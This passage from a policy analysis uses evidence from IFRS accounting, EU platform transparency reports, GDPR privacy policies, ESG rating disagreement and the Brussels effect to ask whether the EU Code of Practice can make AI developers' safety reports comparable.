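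The most direct lesson for safety reports comes from a small study by André and colleagues, who followed the accounts of 187 EU companies. Accounting practices converged significantly between 2003 and 2005, when IFRS became compulsory, but did not converge further overall between 2005 and 2010. In those later years, companies became more alike in how they presented figures but less alike in how they measured them. They could differ because the standards allow more than one method for some items.

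Even when methods differ, a common standard can help readers by making companies disclose which method they used. Bayerlein and Al Farooque studied 18 British companies and couldn't tell from the 2003 accounts how 12 of them had calculated deferred tax (tax due in later years). By 2006, they could tell for all 18. The sample is small, but a reporting standard such as STREAM could bring a similar gain to safety tests.

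### Enforcement, and adoption in name only

If accounts become more informative, investors should be more willing to trade a company's shares. *Mandatory IFRS Reporting Around the World* (Daske, Hail and colleagues, 2008) tested this by comparing more than 3,100 firms that had to switch to IFRS, in 26 countries, with firms elsewhere that didn't have to. The share of days on which nobody traded a firm's stock fell by one percentage point, from a typical level of 27%. The gap between buying and selling prices narrowed by about 6%.

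These gains were detectable only in countries where legal enforcement was fairly strict and companies already had good reasons to be open with investors.

Trading also improved for firms that had voluntarily adopted IFRS years earlier, even though their own standards hadn't changed. In several cases, it improved more for them than for the firms now forced to switch. One explanation is that investors could now compare the early adopters with their competitors. If so, the early adopters should have gained less in industries where many competitors already used IFRS. Daske and colleagues found a difference in that direction, but it was too weak to distinguish from chance.

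Another explanation is that governments tightened enforcement at the same time. Preiato and colleagues built an index of how well countries audit and police company accounts. Between 2002 and 2005, Germany's score rose from 18 to 42 and the UK's from 32 to 54. Changes this large make it unsafe to credit the new standards with everything that followed.

Brochet and colleagues used Britain's switch to IFRS to isolate the effect of comparability. British accounting rules already resembled IFRS, so the switch changed British companies' own reports relatively little, but it made foreign companies' reports easier to compare with them. If this helped outside investors, company insiders should have lost some of their advantage. After the switch, directors and officers at 663 British companies made smaller abnormal profits from buying their own firms' shares. This evidence is indirect, but it suggests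 that comparability had some value of its own.

Companies also differed in how seriously they took the standards. Daske, Hail and colleagues (2013), in *Adopting a Label*, sorted firms into "serious" and "label" adopters based on changes in the firms' incentives, their reporting, and outside scrutiny around the switch. Serious adopters' shares became easier to trade and their cost of capital fell. Label adopters, which took the name of the standards but changed little, saw no such benefit. The pattern was similar for voluntary and compulsory adoption.

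Both studies by Daske and colleagues measure investors' reactions, so they are weaker evidence on whether the reports became alike. Still, they are a reason not to measure convergence by counting signatures. A developer could sign the EU's Code of Practice, write something under every required heading, and tell the AI Office little new. Researchers with access to Model Reports could sort signatories in the same way, for example by whether they began to report sample sizes or to check their graders against human judgments.

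### Platform reports and privacy policies

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to publish regular reports on how they moderate content. The platforms' first reports differed in layout and categories, so in 2024 the Commission adopted a binding template. Platforms had to start collecting data for it in July 2025, and the first reports in the new format were due in early 2026. It is too early to judge how far the template has made the figures comparable, but its adoption shows that the Commission is willing to impose a common format when companies' own formats differ.

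Companies can fill in the same form with figures that mean different things. For instance, platforms must report the error rate of their automated moderation. Suppose a platform's software removes a million posts in six months. Users appeal 20,000 of the removals, and the platform reverses 5,000 (25% of appeals, or 0.5% of all removals). Staff also check a random sample of 1,000 removals and find 40 mistakes (4%).

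| Calculation | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Reversals as a share of all removals | 0.5% |
| Mistakes in the random sample | 4% |
| Reversals as a share of appeals | 25% |

All three percentages are correct. A template with a box for "error rate" makes them look comparable unless it also specifies how to calculate the rate. The random sample gives the best estimate of the software's accuracy, because most people never appeal and those who do are more likely to have a good case.

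Privacy policies have even less structure. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, lists what an organisation must tell people about their personal data, including why the organisation uses it and how long it will keep it, but doesn't prescribe a standard form. If the organisation can't state how long it will keep the data, it can instead give the criteria it uses to decide.

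One company's privacy policy might promise to delete location data after 90 days, while another's says the company keeps it "for as long as necessary to provide our services". Both policies cover the subject, but only the first sets a deadline that a reader can hold the company to. A strict regulator might reject the vague answer, but until one does, a researcher who counts the topics in each policy will score the two companies equally. Chae and colleagues had the same problem with model cards, whose safety sections often contained only general disclaimers.

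### Why ratings of companies disagree

Investors who want to know how a company treats its workers or the environment can buy an environmental, social and governance (ESG) rating. These ratings often disagree about the same company. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, compared ratings from six prominent agencies to find out why. They sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into a common set of categories, which let them compare like with like, and split the disagreement into three parts:

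| Source of disagreement | Share | Example | Nearest equivalent in AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | 56% | Judging labour practices by a company's written policies or by its record of incidents | Different test procedures |
| Scope | 38% | Including lobbying or leaving it out | Different risks covered |
| Weight | 6% | Counting labour practices for more than lobbying | Different views of which risks matter most |

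The agencies disagreed more about the facts of a company than about what was important. Even if they had agreed on which subjects to cover and how much each should count, much of the disagreement would have remained. The exact amount is hard to predict because the choice of subjects, their weights and the assessments of the company affect one another.

These percentages won't carry over to AI, but their order gives reason to doubt that the Code will make safety results comparable. The Code gives signatories a common list of four risks, which addresses part of the scope problem, but it leaves the measurement problem largely unaddressed because it doesn't prescribe metrics.

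Berg and colleagues also found that an agency's overall opinion of a company influenced the scores it gave in particular categories, so a company the agency admired tended to score well in every category. Expert panels that grade AI developers could have the same bias, since a reviewer who trusts a company may read its vague answers generously. Giving each subject to a different reviewer would reduce the problem, as would hiding the company's name where possible.

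Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) nonetheless argue against standardising ESG ratings, which they say would lock in an imperfect measure, invite companies to manipulate it and discourage research into better ones. They also think the existing ratings contain useful information despite the noise. In a later article, also called *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg (2025) supports standardising what companies disclose but warns against regulating how raters interpret it. For AI, that would mean requiring every developer to report the number of attempts and the grader, while leaving outsiders free to disagree about how dangerous the model is.

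Berg adds that credit ratings have an advantage over ESG ratings because they predict a single measurable outcome. A credit rating agency can eventually check whether the borrowers it rated highly repaid their debts. Some AI safety metrics can be checked in a similar way. For example, a developer can compare the results of its factual error test with the errors users later report. But no record of outcomes exists to test the claim that a model is unlikely to help anyone build a biological weapon, so two developers can disagree about that risk for years without either being proved wrong.

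### The Brussels effect

EU rules can also change what companies do outside the EU. The legal scholar Anu Bradford called this the "Brussels effect" in a 2012 article and a 2020 book. A company that has to change its product for Europe may find it cheaper to sell the changed version everywhere than to maintain two. Other governments may copy the EU's law.

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, adapted Bradford's argument to the first draft of the AI Act. They give five conditions that make companies more likely to follow EU rules worldwide:

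- The EU market is large, and multinational companies serve much of it.
- The EU's rules are stricter than other countries' in at least some respects.
- The EU has the expertise to write workable rules and the capacity to punish companies that break them.
- Demand and supply don't shrink much when the rules raise costs or reduce quality.
- Keeping separate versions for Europe and elsewhere costs more than using the European version everywhere.

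The last condition depends on which option costs less. If following an EU rule outside Europe would cost a company €2 million and keeping a separate product would cost €5 million, it will follow the rule everywhere. Separate versions are especially expensive when a rule affects a decision early in development, because the company then has to build and maintain two systems.

Siegmann and Anderljung expected some of the duties for high-risk systems to spread in this way, including those on risk management, record-keeping and accuracy. They expected only a very weak effect from the duty to tell people that they are talking to a chatbot, because a company can show the notice only to European users. They thought the disclosure rules in the Digital Services Act could spread as long as disclosing the information didn't seriously harm the company. If Google had to publish its whole search model,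 for example, websites could exploit it to climb the rankings, so Google might keep a separate system for Europe.

These predictions predate the Act's final duties for general-purpose models, but the reasoning applies to those duties too. A developer normally sells the same model in Europe and America, so a test it runs for the AI Office also covers the model it sells in America. If the test reveals a serious weakness, the developer will probably fix it for everyone. The law could therefore improve safety testing worldwide even if nobody outside the Commission sees the results.

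The report on that test can easily stay in Europe. Alder, the invented developer from earlier sections, can send a full Model Report to the AI Office and publish a short system card, and the only extra work is deciding what to leave out. Alder may also consider the details commercially sensitive, which is the exception Siegmann and Anderljung made for disclosure rules.

A public card is different because Alder can't keep it in one region. Americans and Europeans can read each other's cards, so a less informative edition for one group would achieve nothing. The government that requires the most public detail therefore effectively sets the minimum for readers everywhere.

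At present, that government is often not the EU. California requires a public report with every new frontier model, while the Code requires a public summary only where necessary. The EU's rules on publication therefore fail the second condition, because they aren't stricter than California's. However, only the Code requires companies to cover harmful manipulation, and Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI now do so in frameworks that people outside Europe can also read. This is the clearest sign of a Brussels effect in public documents so far.

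Siegmann and Anderljung thought that other governments might also copy the Act, and that American states such as California were more likely to do so than the federal government. California has since passed a law that, like the Code, calls for a framework and a report on each model. But the law defines catastrophic risk differently from the Code and has different rules on publication, so calling it a copy would be an exaggeration.

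### Which conditions hold for AI safety reports?

Four conditions recur in these cases: a binding template, defined measures, outside checking, and enforcement. The table omits ESG ratings because Berg and colleagues studied how rating agencies judge companies, not how companies follow a reporting rule.

| | Company accounts | Platform reports | Privacy policies | Model Reports for the AI Office | Public system cards |
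|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding template | Partly, with some choice of presentation | Yes, since 2024 | No | No, only a list of contents | No |
| Defined measures | Mostly, with some choice of method | Partly | No | No | No |
| Outside checking | Auditors | Yearly audits of the largest platforms | Not routine | Outside evaluators, with exceptions | Voluntary, until Illinois audits begin in 2028 |
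| Enforcement | Varies by country | Fines | Fines | Fines for breaches of the Act, since August 2026 | State laws, which require few details |

The evidence is strongest for enforcement, since the benefits of IFRS disappeared where enforcement was weak. The AI Office now has the legal powers it needs, but the Code's vaguer requirements will be hard to enforce.

Defined measures probably matter most for comparing results, and they are what AI safety reports lack most completely. The accounts that André and colleagues studied and the ratings that Berg and colleagues studied both suggest that measurements can still differ when presentation or subject matter is agreed. The case for a template is weaker for now because the reports most relevant to it are so new.

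A financial auditor checks whether a company applied known rules correctly, whereas an outside evaluator of an AI model usually designs and runs new tests. These tests can reveal dangers that the developer missed, but they also add another set of figures that can't be compared with anyone else's. Safety reports would benefit from both kinds of check.

### Where the comparison is weak

Accountants had agreed on units of measurement long before the EU harmonised accounting standards. Two companies may disagree about what a building is worth, but both state its value in money, and a reader can convert pounds into euros. Companies also report over fixed periods, and many of their transactions leave invoices and bank statements. IFRS needed to set rules for certain items within a system that already worked.

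AI developers have no such system, and there is no way to convert Alder's 4% attack success rate into a figure comparable with Birch's 20%. To reach the position that accountants were in before 2005, developers would first have to agree what counts as an attack, an attempt and a success. Even then, attackers would keep inventing new methods, so this year's definition could miss next year's most important attacks. The limited success of IFRS may therefore overstate what a similar law could do for safety reports.

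Company accounts and Model Reports also have different readers. Company accounts are public, so investors can reward clear ones by paying more for the company's shares. Only the Commission, and any evaluators or other parties with whom the developer shares a Model Report, can reward the developer for making it clear. The AI Office therefore has to use enforcement to get the clear reporting that investors partly encourage through their choice of investments.

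In one respect, the AI Office has an easier job than accounting regulators had, because only a few developers make models with systemic risk, while national authorities had to police thousands of companies. One team could read every Model Report, notice that two developers had calculated the same figure differently, and ask both to recalculate it. But with so few developers, researchers can't run the statistical tests that Daske and colleagues used on thousands of firms.

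Accounting also had more time. Beuselinck and colleagues found that companies' accounts in 14 EU countries grew more alike over about 15 years, starting long before IFRS became compulsory. In Germany, Salewski and colleagues found better accounting in the fifth to eighth years after the switch to IFRS than in the first four, as companies, auditors and users gained experience. On that schedule, a similar improvement in safety reports would begin to show in about 2030. By then, developers will have replaced today's models, and probably most of today's tests, many times over.
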